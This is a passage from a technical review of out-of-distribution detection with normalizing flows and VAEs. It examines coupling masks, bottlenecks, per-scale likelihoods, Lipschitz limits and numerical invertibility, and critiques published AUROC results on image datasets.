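If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP flows on FashionMNIST and on CelebA. The flows had eight coupling layers and no reshaping steps, and differed only in the mask. The checkerboard mask allows both mechanisms. The horizontal mask hides the neighbours but still allows co-adaptation. The cycle mask divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant. Information about a quadrant must therefore pass through three layers before a fourth can use it to change that quadrant.

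The results followed the predicted order. With the checkerboard mask, MNIST scored above FashionMNIST and SVHN scored above CelebA. With the horizontal mask, the unfamiliar data still scored higher on average, but by less. With the cycle mask, FashionMNIST scored higher than MNIST on average, while CelebA scored slightly below SVHN.

The three flows have the same number of layers, but a cycle-mask layer changes only a quarter of the image. Eight layers therefore update each pixel twice, compared with four times under the other two masks. Some of the improvement could come from the cycle-mask flow being weaker in general, and the experiment does not control for this.

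### Narrowing the network

The second restriction keeps the masks unchanged and limits how much information the network inside each layer can carry. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a bottleneck after the network's middle layer, made of one fully connected layer that compresses the signal to l numbers and another that expands it again. With a small l, the network cannot copy its input to its output and can carry little information from earlier layers. They set l to 10, 50 and 100 on FashionMNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and to 30, 80 and 150 on CelebA.

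For models trained on FashionMNIST, the restriction worked at every width. With l = 100, the clothing scored higher than the digits but the two distributions overlapped noticeably, and at 50 and 10 the clothing scored much higher. As l shrank, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of FashionMNIST stayed about the same. The activations of the l = 10 model suggest that this happened because it could no longer fill in the hidden pixels of a digit. In the middle layers, its predictions looked like pieces of clothing.

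On CelebA, narrower bottlenecks also improved the ranking, but SVHN still scored slightly higher even at the narrowest width. Kirichenko and colleagues do not explain why the two pairs differ. One possibility is that many house-number images are nearly uniform in colour, so a few numbers are enough to guess most of their pixels. Thirty numbers, for example, can hold the average colours of ten patches.

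| Restriction | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST higher, smaller gap | SVHN higher, smaller gap |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher at all widths | SVHN slightly higher |

All of these results are likelihood histograms, without AUROCs, so it is hard to say how good a detector any of the restricted flows would be. One dataset's likelihoods can be higher on average than another's while the two still overlap a lot. Kirichenko and colleagues argue in general that the properties that let flows generate high-fidelity images can harm detection, so these restrictions would be expected to make samples worse. They print samples from every model but do not measure sample quality or report bits per dimension, so the results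 don't show how much worse.

The restrictions put FashionMNIST above MNIST, but none put CelebA above SVHN. The first pair is also easier to correct, because Kim and Yoon's retrained Glow and Residual Flow ranked FashionMNIST above MNIST without any such restriction, and so did a constant-volume flow of the NICE type.

### Taking away convolution

Kirichenko and colleagues kept convolutional networks inside their layers. Convolutions apply the same weights to every small neighbourhood, which itself favours local patterns. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) replaced the convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every visible value can affect every output from the start.

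On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the fully connected Glow reached an AUROC of 81, compared with 15 for the convolutional one. It also fitted far worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. Most of the trained model's advantage over raw 8-bit storage comes from local regularities, and a network that has to find them without convolution evidently misses many. In the fully connected model, Schirrmeister and colleagues also cut the number of steps per scale from 32 to 8 and replaced Glow's learned channel mixing with fixed random projections, to keep training fast and stable. They built the model to show the influence of architecture and did not try to make it fit well, so the 1.9-bit gap may overstate the effect of giving up convolution on fit.

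Several of their other tests point to local detail as the main source of the likelihood:

- They measured how far each pixel lies from the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. This crude score ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow did, with rank correlations above 0.83.
- They trained a small Glow on separate 8 by 8 patches and added up the patch likelihoods. The totals correlated above 0.95 with those of a full Glow, although the small model could not relate one patch to another.
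- They combined two images by taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and its position (the phase) from the other. To a person, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the phase. Its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the other image and below 0.05 with that of the one it resembles.

Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images (a very broad collection of small pictures) ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models.

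### Scoring each scale separately

Glow processes an image at several scales, and after each scale except the last it sends half of the remaining values directly to the latent space. Schirrmeister and colleagues' version has three scales, on grids of 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, and the last scale produces a quarter of the latent values. The log-likelihood is the sum of the three scales' contributions, so each contribution can be used as a score by itself. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a large set of scene photographs.

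| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales | 8.8 | 51.7 | 69.3 |
| 16 by 16 | 7.0 | 50.7 | 70.3 |
| 8 by 8 | 13.5 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| 4 by 4 | 92.9 | 60.0 | 82.8 |

The last scale's contribution to the log-likelihood separates house numbers from photographs, but the contributions of the first two scales vary much more between images and hide this difference in the total. Schirrmeister and colleagues also exchanged latent values between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image. The recognizable content of the resulting image came from whichever original supplied the last scale.

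This changes the score but not the flow, so the inversion in the full likelihood remains. It still shows that an ordinary coupling flow contains information that could separate the two datasets. The gain is smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, and it should be small wherever the unfamiliar data differ mainly in fine detail. Schirrmeister and colleagues expected a small gain for brain scans, where they trained on one type of magnetic resonance image and tested on three others. The last scale scored 59.2 there, against 53.3 for the full likelihood.

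### A gate inside the coupling layer

In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) report near-perfect detection after adding what they call an attention mechanism to each coupling layer. The mechanism is a single number c, either 1 or 0, that multiplies the log-scale and the shift. The layer works normally when c = 1 and leaves its input unchanged when c = 0.

Kumar and colleagues prove that when c = 0 the whole flow returns its input, so the image's likelihood is the standard Gaussian density of its raw pixels. For 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the log-likelihood ranges from about −4,360 nats for a white image to −2,820 for a black one. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 3.464 bits per dimension, and a flow that fits equally well gives CIFAR-10 test images about +9,700 nats in the same units. (The figures in nats are calculated from the formula,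 not taken from the paper.) As long as the flow fits reasonably well, an image with c = 0 will rank below the familiar ones.

A test outside the flow, which the proof does not cover, decides when c is 0. An encoder reduces each image to 32 numbers. A two-sample test, the maximum mean discrepancy, then compares a batch of 50 test images with 250 training images to judge whether the two groups could come from the same distribution. If the p-value is below 0.05, all 50 images get c = 0. The guarantee therefore covers only images in batches that the test has already rejected. An unfamiliar image in a batch that passes goes through an ordinary coupling flow, with the biases described above.

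Kumar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and report an AUROC of 100 against SVHN, CelebA, MNIST and several others. Against Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs they shrank to the same size, the AUROC was 55.6. They attribute the lower score to overlapping object classes and lost resolution.

The scores on familiar data suggest that the gate accounts for nearly all of InFlow's detection performance. If the gate wrongly rejects a share r of familiar batches and the flow scores the rest like training images, the AUROC should be 0.5 + r/2, which is 52.5% at a p-value threshold of 0.05 and 55% at 0.1. Kumar and colleagues report 52.5% and 54.8% for a model trained on CelebA and tested on new CelebA images. InFlow is best understood as a test on groups of images with a flow attached, so comparing it with detectors that judge one image at a time is unfair. In practice, unfamiliar images rarely arrive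 in batches of 50 from the same source.

### Using the bias on purpose

A flow that assigns higher likelihoods to smooth images is useful when the anomalies are rougher than the training data. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection of Melanoma with Wavelet-based Normalizing Flows*, Valiuddin, Viviers and colleagues (2022) trained flows on images of benign skin lesions and treated malignant ones as out-of-distribution. Malignant lesions tend to be larger, with irregular borders and uneven colour, so a flow that penalizes texture should give them lower likelihoods.

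An ordinary Glow on colour images of 128 by 128 pixels reached an AUROC of 73. Converting the images to grey, so that the model could not use correlations between colour channels, and using a single scale raised this to 75. Valiuddin and colleagues then strengthened the texture bias with Wavelet Flow, which applies the Haar transform and models the fine details given the coarse averages. It reached 78. Its finest level, which can be trained separately, has 1.25 million parameters, against 159 million for the colour Glow. The intermediate levels were the most useful, but picking the best would have required malignant examples, so the final score averages all levels from 4 by 4 pixels upwards.

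The errors were also what one would expect from a texture detector. Hairs on the skin lowered the likelihood of benign images, and the malignant images with high likelihoods looked much like benign ones.

Valiuddin and colleagues also tried different masks to reduce co-adaptation and found no improvement. This is the only independent test of the mask idea among these studies, but it is not a strong one, because blocking the bias should help when the bias favours the unfamiliar data, and here it already disfavoured them.

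### Models without coupling layers

PixelCNN has no coupling layers, yet it shows the same inversion. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved version, alongside Glow. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 12.6 for PixelCNN++ and 8.8 for Glow. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it was 13.7 and 10.3 respectively. Residual Flow has no coupling masks either, and Kim and Yoon's version also showed the inversion, with an AUROC of 1.6 for CelebA against SVHN.

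Co-adaptation between coupling layers therefore cannot be necessary for the inversion. The objection is much weaker against the explanation that models predict pixels from their neighbours. An autoregressive model can use the pixels just above and to the left of the one it predicts, much as a coupling layer with a checkerboard mask uses neighbouring pixels, and these predictions are easy in a smooth image. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only affine coupling flows and hypothesize that many of their conclusions extend to other types of flow.

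If so, changing the masks addresses one form of a more general problem and is unlikely to solve it fully. The likelihood of any model that fits photographs well will reflect how predictable the pixels are, because pixel-level detail accounts for most of the bits. This fits the mask and bottleneck experiments, which reduced the inversion in every case but removed it only for the easier pair.

Architectures seem to differ in how they treat local detail, although the evidence is mixed. Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 model by that of a second model trained on Tiny Images, to cancel what all small images have in common. With Glow as both models, the AUROC against SVHN rose to 93.9. Dividing Glow's likelihood by PixelCNN++'s gave only 16.6. They explain this by saying that PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images much better than Glow does but has a smaller advantage on SVHN,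 and they conclude that the two models should have the same architecture. But dividing PixelCNN++'s likelihood by Glow's gave 94.8, slightly better than the 94.4 from using PixelCNN++ for both.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the mask or bottleneck experiments. In the closest recent work, *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025) compared Glow, a coupling flow, with a continuous-time flow, which moves points along a learned differential equation and has no coupling layers. They used simulated maps of the matter in the universe, of the kind astronomers infer from slight distortions in the images of distant galaxies. They altered 304 test maps in three ways: blurring them slightly, halving all their values, or blanking out half of the map in a chessboard of small blocks. Glow misjudged the altered maps,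 while the continuous-time flow detected all of them.

Diao and colleagues attribute Glow's failure to its architecture, and cite Kirichenko and colleagues for the explanation. Their comparison supports this diagnosis for Glow but doesn't isolate the coupling layers, because the two models also differ in their networks and training objectives. It also doesn't show that continuous-time flows generally avoid the failure. Cao and colleagues found it in such flows for speech, and VDM, a closely related diffusion model, was close to chance at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

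## Comparisons of Lipschitz-limited density models with others

Invertible residual flows are restricted by the Lipschitz limit on the branch g in each block x + g(x), and have no masks to redesign. Using raw likelihood, the Residual Flow that Kim and Yoon retrained was even worse than their Glow at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN. In a broader comparison in 2024, Osada and colleagues studied five flows, two of which have the Lipschitz limit. They measured how each term of the likelihood responds to image complexity, then tested detection with their own score.

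### Five flows on images of controlled complexity

Osada and colleagues define an image's complexity as the length of its losslessly compressed JPEG2000 file divided by the number of pixel values. They made two sets of same-sized images that vary in complexity.

- The first set starts from random colour noise. They averaged the noise over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and enlarged the result back to 32 by 32. Blocks of 1 leave the noise as it is, and a block of 32 gives a single colour.
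- The second set starts from 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. Averaging over blocks made them simpler, and adding up to 32 small patches of weak noise in random places made them more complex.

One comparison covered five models trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, constant-volume Glow, i-ResNet (the invertible residual network of Behrmann and colleagues), Residual Flow and an integer discrete flow. The last is a 2019 design for lossless compression that maps integers to integers, so its volume term is always zero.

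The latent density rose as image complexity fell in all ten pairings of a flow with an image set. In the four flows with a Gaussian latent, simpler images were therefore mapped closer to the centre of the Gaussian. The volume term can vary only in Glow, i-ResNet and Residual Flow, and there it also rose as images became simpler. In these three flows, both terms therefore raise the likelihood of simple images, with or without a Lipschitz limit.

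The movement towards the centre also explains an odd result for Glow. The table gives the AUROC (%) on the noise images for the test that flags unusual distances from the centre.

| Block size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 100 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 99.97 |

Fine noise falls far outside the shell where CIFAR-10 images gather, and coarse noise falls well inside it. Noise in blocks of 2 or 4 pixels falls close to the shell, so the test misses it. Osada and colleagues suggest that SVHN images of house numbers also reach the shell by coincidence, and that a flow would place them farther out than photographs if they were not so simple. This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe where the images would fall without the effect of their simplicity.

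### The inequality behind the hypothesis

The explanation uses a local Lipschitz constant, L_A, the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances within a small region. The derivation compares an image x, whose latent point is z, with the images that nearby latent points produce.

1. Pick random latent points z′ near z and run the flow backwards to get images x′. A point z′ can be a distance ε or more from z only if x′ is at least ε/L_A from x.
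2. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be large, given its average. Here, the share of points z′ at distance ε or more is at most L_A²/ε² times the average squared distance between x′ and x.
3. That average squared distance grows with the complexity of x. Osada and colleagues checked this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They took one noise image for each block size and sampled 1,024 latent points within a radius of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 around it. The logarithm of the average squared distance rose roughly in a straight line with complexity.

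Together these steps give

(ε²/L_A²) · (1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(C(x)),

where P is the probability that a latent point lies within ε of z, C(x) is the complexity and C₁ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so P must be close to one or L_A must be large. Osada and colleagues take a large P to mean that z lies in a dense part of the latent space, which for a Gaussian is near the centre. A large L_A permits a large volume term, because the determinant cannot exceed L_A^d.

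The claim about dense regions does not follow from the inequality. In the derivation, P is a fraction of points sampled from a small region around z, so it depends on how they are sampled, not on how far z is from the centre. Substituting the Gaussian probability of the ball does not help either, because in 3,072 dimensions any small ball holds almost none of the probability, even at the centre, so 1 − P is practically one everywhere.

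With P fixed, the inequality only constrains L_A. Suppose that latent points at distance 1 from z produce images about 0.5 away from a complex image but only 0.02 away from a simple one. The flow must then stretch distances by a factor of at least 2 near the complex image and at least 50 near the simple one. (This criticism and the example are elementary and do not come from a paper.) The derivation therefore supports the explanation of the volume term, but the evidence for the explanation of the latent term comes from the plots. The plots agree across five quite different flows, so the pattern looks solid even though its explanation is incomplete.

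### What the Lipschitz limit does to the two terms

If simple images need a large local stretch, a flow with a tight Lipschitz limit should be less able to raise their volume term. Osada and colleagues argue similarly in an appendix on how sensitivity to complexity depends on architecture. In their ranking, the latent term responds least to complexity in Glow, more in i-ResNet and Residual Flow, and most in constant-volume Glow and the integer flow. When the volume is fixed, any change in likelihood must come from the latent term. Constant-volume Glow pushed the finest noise images so far from the centre that the plots omit them.

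They wrongly attribute the residual flows' middle position to a Lipschitz constant of at most one for the whole map. The limit applies to each branch g, so a block x + g(x) can stretch distances by up to 1 + L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. A map that never stretched distances would have a volume term of at most zero, so it could not score better than 9.3 bits per dimension, which is worse than storing the raw pixels. Residual Flow reached 3.28 on CIFAR-10, so its map must stretch distances by a factor of at least 66 somewhere, by the same calculation that gave a minimum of 58 for Glow.

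The ranking may still describe the plots correctly, but the stated reason for it does not hold, and the flows differ in many other ways that could produce it. The ranking also concerns only how a change in likelihood divides between the volume term and the latent term. If a Lipschitz limit moved part of the advantage of simple images from the volume term to the latent term, their total likelihood would stay the same, and so would any ranking of images by total likelihood.

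### Detection with compressed size as a second variable

Osada and colleagues conclude that a flow's likelihood is untrustworthy, and their detector does not use it. For each image, they compute the latent log-density and the complexity. They leave out the volume term because it depends on the architecture and takes a lot of computation for residual flows. They then fit a mixture of three Gaussians to these pairs for 1,024 training images and flag test images that are improbable under the mixture. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

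| Trained on | Tested against | Glow | i-ResNet | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.47 | 87.51 | 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 83.15 | 62.27 | 99.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.59 | 61.98 | 93.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise in blocks of 4 | 100 | 10.80 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.01 | 89.60 | 65.96 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.96 | 98.86 | 63.76 |
| SVHN | LSUN towers | 99.86 | 99.03 | 57.04 |

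None of these figures is based on raw likelihood. Residual Flow scored 93.51 on SVHN, while Kim and Yoon got 2.6 from its likelihood. The two results come from different runs, but the change of score is the obvious reason for the gap. On SVHN, most of the detection performance comes from the compressed size. With Glow, the latent distance alone was no better than guessing, and an older score that adds the compressed size to the log-likelihood gave 94.1, better than all three flows in the table.

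The CelebA results for models trained on CIFAR-10 are more informative about the flows, because compressed size does not distinguish these two datasets and the latent term has to separate them. Residual Flow scores 38 points higher than i-ResNet, with Glow between them. Among the models trained on SVHN, the order reverses: Residual Flow is the weakest, and i-ResNet leads it by 35 points on CelebA. If the Lipschitz limit determined these results, one would expect the two limited flows to perform similarly.

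The combined score also fails on a pair that gives plain likelihood no trouble. With MNIST as the training set and FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data, i-ResNet scored 61.0, while Kirichenko and colleagues got nearly 100 from the likelihoods of RealNVP and Glow. (The corresponding results for models trained on FashionMNIST are hard to use, because they list identical figures for MNIST and notMNIST under every method, probably through a copying error.)

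Osada and colleagues report raw likelihood only for PixelCNN++, and its sign looks reversed. They give it 83.4 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 1.9 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Subtracting both from 100 gives 16.6 and 98.1, which agree with the usual inversion. They also report perfect detection of single-colour images, to which density models normally assign very high likelihoods.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the Lipschitz constant

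The five flows differ in far more than their Lipschitz limits. Unlike the residual flows, Glow uses coupling layers, in 32 steps at each of three scales. Osada and colleagues trained Glow themselves, for 45,100 updates on each small dataset. For Residual Flow, they used a published CIFAR-10 model and trained an SVHN model with the same settings. Residual Flow did best with the published model and worst with the one they trained. Poor training on SVHN could explain the drop, but they report one figure per model and no likelihoods in bits per dimension, so it is hard to know.

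Comparing i-ResNet with Residual Flow does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz limit. Residual Flow has the looser limit, but Chen and colleagues also changed several other parts of the design. Residual Flow did better than i-ResNet when trained on CIFAR-10 and worse when trained on SVHN.

Flows with the same Lipschitz limit L on each branch can have very different overall limits if their depths differ. With L = 0.5, each block can multiply the product of the flow's forward and inverse Lipschitz constants by up to 3, and with L = 0.8 by up to 9. Twenty blocks at L = 0.5 therefore allow the same maximum product as ten blocks at L = 0.8, about 3.5 billion.

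A fair test would be to train one residual flow several times with the same depth, data and schedule, changing only L, and to report both the AUROC of the raw likelihood and the bits per dimension. Bits per dimension matter because a tight limit also worsens the fit. Schönlieb and Iske trained such a series, but on two-dimensional shapes, and they measured only the fit.

### Autoencoders with a Lipschitz-limited encoder

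A Lipschitz limit is easier to impose on a variational autoencoder (VAE) because its encoder need not be invertible. But the encoder reduces an image to a few dozen numbers, so limiting how much it can stretch distances does not bound the likelihood, and very different images may still have the same code.

Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, limit the encoder to squeeze familiar and unfamiliar images into the same small part of the latent space, whereas the usual aim is to push unfamiliar images away. They argue that an unlimited encoder places unfamiliar images arbitrarily, sometimes far from the centre and sometimes among the familiar codes. If all images must fit in a small region, the unfamiliar ones should land in its holes, the places between familiar codes where small steps in the latent space produce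 very different images.

Their score, the hole indicator, tests for this instability directly. It samples several latent vectors from the encoder's distribution for an image, computes the likelihood of the image given each of them, and takes the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods.

To enforce the limit, Glazunov and Zarras rescale the weights of every layer and use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts values instead of cutting off the negative ones. Lipschitz-limited networks with ordinary activations cannot represent the absolute value function, but those with GroupSort can. To limit the whole network's Lipschitz constant to M, they limit the constant of each of its K layers to M^(1/K).

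If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and distance is the largest difference in any single value, two images are at most 1 apart. With an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is M, each latent coordinate can therefore differ by at most M between any two images. In a test with M = 1 and a 10-dimensional latent space, an ordinary VAE trained on MNIST placed some unfamiliar images as far as seven standard deviations from the centre, while the Lipschitz-limited VAE kept familiar and unfamiliar images within the same narrow range.

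The main detection results are for models with looser limits, M = 5 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and M = 10 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model and score | MNIST against FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE, likelihood | 99.99 | 54.03 | 61.08 |
| Ordinary VAE, likelihood corrected for compressed size | 0.00 | 99.17 | 95.87 |
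| Limited VAE, hole indicator | 99.87 | 99.69 | 91.76 |

The hole indicator is the most consistent of the three, although the correction for compressed size beats it on CIFAR-10. But the table changes the model and the score together. It gives no hole indicator for the ordinary VAE and no likelihood for the limited one, so readers cannot tell whether the limit improved the likelihood ranking. A limit of 10 is also very loose, because it lets each latent coordinate range from −5 to 5, which covers practically all of a standard Gaussian.

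In a separate test, Glazunov and Zarras applied the hole indicator to both models. They multiplied the pixel values of nearly black images by larger and larger factors and recorded the detection score in percent.

| Brightness factor | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.69 | 53.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Limited VAE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.48 | 99.36 | 95.32 | 99.48 | 95.70 |

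This is the paper's best evidence that the Lipschitz-limited model behaves differently under the same score. The ordinary VAE fails completely on the brighter images, while the limited one detects them all fairly well. However, the test uses only one kind of artificial image, and the networks also differ in architecture. The ordinary VAE is convolutional with standard activations, and the limited one has fully connected layers and GroupSort. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glow also detected MNIST far better than the convolutional one, so the Lipschitz limit may not explain the whole difference.

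Glazunov and Zarras fixed the encoder's Lipschitz constant at 1, trained VAEs on FashionMNIST with decoder constants of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and found that the hole indicator became worse at out-of-distribution detection as the decoder constant shrank. This makes sense because a decoder that changes slowly produces similar images from neighbouring codes, and the indicator depends on those images being different. The result fits their account of the holes and means that a Lipschitz limit can help or harm the same detector depending on which network it applies to.

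The score itself looks less impressive in their first illustration. They trained a VAE on only the digits 0 and 1, using a spherical latent space, which is bounded without any Lipschitz limit. The other digits landed in the gap between the two clusters, as they had predicted, and the hole indicator reached 89.1. The likelihood of an ordinary VAE with the same number of latent dimensions reached 96.8 on the same task.

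### A guarantee that needs Lipschitz conditions

Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, prove a detection guarantee for VAEs that relies on nearly the opposite properties. The encoder must map distant images to distant codes. They call it co-Lipschitz with degrees K and k if, up to a factor of two, the distance between any two images is at most K times the distance between their codes, plus k. An upper limit on stretching, such as the one Glazunov and Zarras impose, does not ensure this. A small Lipschitz constant L for the decoder also strengthens the guarantee, whereas it weakened the hole indicator.

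The theorem assumes that most familiar and unfamiliar images are at least a distance m apart, and that the VAE reconstructs every familiar image with an error of at most r, where r is less than m/2. If the encoder is co-Lipschitz, or the decoder has a constant L no larger than K, then at least one of two things holds for most pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image:

- their codes are at least (m − k)/K apart;
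- the reconstruction error of the unfamiliar image is at least m·(2K − L)/(2K) − r + kL/(2K).

With m = 10, r = 1, K = L = 5 and k = 0, either the codes are at least 2 apart, or the VAE reconstructs the unfamiliar image with an error of at least 4, four times the worst error on familiar images. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same code as a familiar one, a decoder that changes slowly must produce nearly the same reconstruction for both. That reconstruction resembles the familiar image, so it is far from the unfamiliar one.

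The constants are the weak point. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are difficult to check and that they do not know how to enforce them. The co-Lipschitz condition can also be satisfied trivially. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, are never more than about 55 apart, so every encoder meets the condition with k of about 55. But m − k is then zero or negative, which makes the guarantee about codes vacuous. The distance m also cannot be known in advance, because it depends on the unfamiliar data.

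Huang and colleagues also show that a continuous encoder with fewer latent values than pixels can give almost the same code to images that are arbitrarily far apart, which is a reason to make the latent space large. But their bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the number of latent values, which is a reason to make it small. They therefore train two VAEs, one with around 1,000 latent values and one with only one or two. From the large VAE they take the lengths of the code's mean and standard deviation vectors, and from the small one they take the reconstruction error. A standard outlier detector then combines the three numbers.

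The results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN are strong, but they provide little evidence about the Lipschitz reasoning. A VAE's likelihood bound had an AUROC of 8, and the three numbers taken from one VAE reached 99. The pair of VAEs, which the theorem motivated, reached 98. The pair did better than the three numbers from one VAE on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs (65 compared with 61) and worse on FashionMNIST against MNIST (95 compared with 100). Huang and colleagues did not estimate K or L for any trained network, so it is unknown whether the conditions held even approximately.

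Baseline results for the likelihood of an unrestricted VAE vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glazunov and Zarras report 61, while Huang and colleagues report 8. A gain of that size from a Lipschitz limit would therefore be little evidence that the limit helped, unless the limited and unrestricted models shared the same network, training and score.

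## Numerical tests of invertibility on unfamiliar inputs

The comparisons so far assumed that each model's computed likelihood was correct. A flow's likelihood is a density only if its map is invertible, and the proofs of invertibility assume exact arithmetic. Computers round every result, usually to about seven significant digits. Some flows magnify the rounding errors so much that running an image forwards and then backwards gives a different image or infinite values. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens on familiar and unfamiliar images.

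### How an inverse explodes

The inverse of an affine coupling layer, y = x·exp(s) + t, is x = (y − t)·exp(−s). If rounding changes y by e, the recovered x changes by e·exp(−s). With s = −20, exp(−s) is about 4.9 × 10^8. Single-precision numbers, the usual format in neural networks, have a rounding error of up to 6 × 10^−8 for values near 1. The recovered x can therefore be off by about 29, while pixel values typically run from 0 to 1.

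With t = 1, the layer multiplies x = 0.5 by exp(−20), which gives about 10^−9, and adds 1. The sum rounds to exactly 1, as it does for every x between about −14 and 29, so the inverse returns 0 for all of these inputs.

Several mild layers can cause as much reconstruction error as one extreme layer. Behrmann and colleagues built a toy network in which each layer multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Nine such layers shrink differences slightly more than a single layer with s = −20, and the reconstruction error grew rapidly as they added layers. The error stayed small in a network that only added the shift. In general, the reconstruction error is at most the forward rounding error times the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, plus the rounding error from computing the inverse.

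They also prove that if the network that computes the shift has Lipschitz constant K, a shift-only layer and its inverse both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + K over all inputs, and that an affine layer has no such global bound. The affine layer's scale depends on x_id, so a small change in x_id changes the output in proportion to x_change, which can be arbitrarily large. Any bound for an affine layer holds only within a bounded region of inputs and loosens as the region grows.

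Maximum-likelihood training gives some protection against numerical non-invertibility near the training data. The volume term sums the logarithms of the map's stretching factors, so raising one factor from 0.001 to 0.01 gains as much as raising another from 1 to 10, but the latent term penalizes the second change far more. An affine network that Behrmann and colleagues trained only to classify CIFAR-10 images had a smallest stretching factor of 1.9 × 10^−12 and could not reconstruct its inputs. When they added the flow objective with a tiny weight, the smallest factor rose to 0.035, with no loss of accuracy. However, the flow objective is applied only at the training images, and a detector also has to score other images.

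### Reconstruction tests

Behrmann and colleagues ran 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset forwards and backwards through published Glow and Residual Flow models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images for which Glow returned infinite values, and the average reconstruction error on the remaining images. Residual Flow never returned infinite values. The Places dataset consists of scene photographs.

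| Test images | Glow, infinite | Glow, error on the rest | Residual Flow, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | none left | 0.002 to 0.017 |

Glow failed the invertibility tests on every unfamiliar dataset except SVHN, whose images it reconstructed slightly more accurately than CIFAR-10 images. Exploding inverses are therefore unlikely to explain why Glow gives SVHN's house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's photographs. Published AUROCs for Glow on scene photographs are more doubtful, since they may include scores from images on which the numerical computation failed.

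Residual Flow's errors on CIFAR-10 were about 460 times Glow's, probably because Residual Flow finds its inverse by iteration and stops before the answer is exact. In a separate test on celebrity portraits, its errors were visible after five iterations but disappeared once the iteration converged.

Behrmann and colleagues also tried a milder restriction, keeping each scale in the coupling layers between 0.5 and 1. They compared three large flows on two-dimensional data with both coordinates between −4 and 4. The ordinary affine flow gave undefined densities outside that square. The flow with restricted scales gave finite densities, but its inverse still exploded in places outside the data. A Residual Flow reconstructed points accurately everywhere.

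Inversion can also fail on familiar data. Behrmann and colleagues took a training portrait and searched for the version with the worst reconstruction among those that the uniform training noise can produce. They found versions that look identical to the original but made both affine flows, with ordinary and with restricted scales, return undefined values. Residual Flow stayed stable, but they note that the comparison was not entirely fair because memory limits restricted the search to five steps of its inverse.

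Depth may explain why the restricted scales were not enough. A scale of at least 0.5 lets each layer's inverse magnify an error by at most 2 through the scale. But in a Glow with 96 coupling layers, 48 of them can change the same value, and 2^48 is about 3 × 10^14. (This is an elementary calculation and does not come from a paper.)

Restricting the scales did not worsen likelihood on CIFAR-10, where the restricted flow reached 3.50 bits per dimension, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary affine flow and 3.55 for a shift-only flow. Only the ordinary affine flow was unstable on images it had generated.

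### When the score is no longer a likelihood

Computing a likelihood requires only the forward pass, so the inverse can explode without causing a visible error. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful on inputs where this happens, because the change-of-variables formula, which assumes that every latent point comes from exactly one input, no longer applies.

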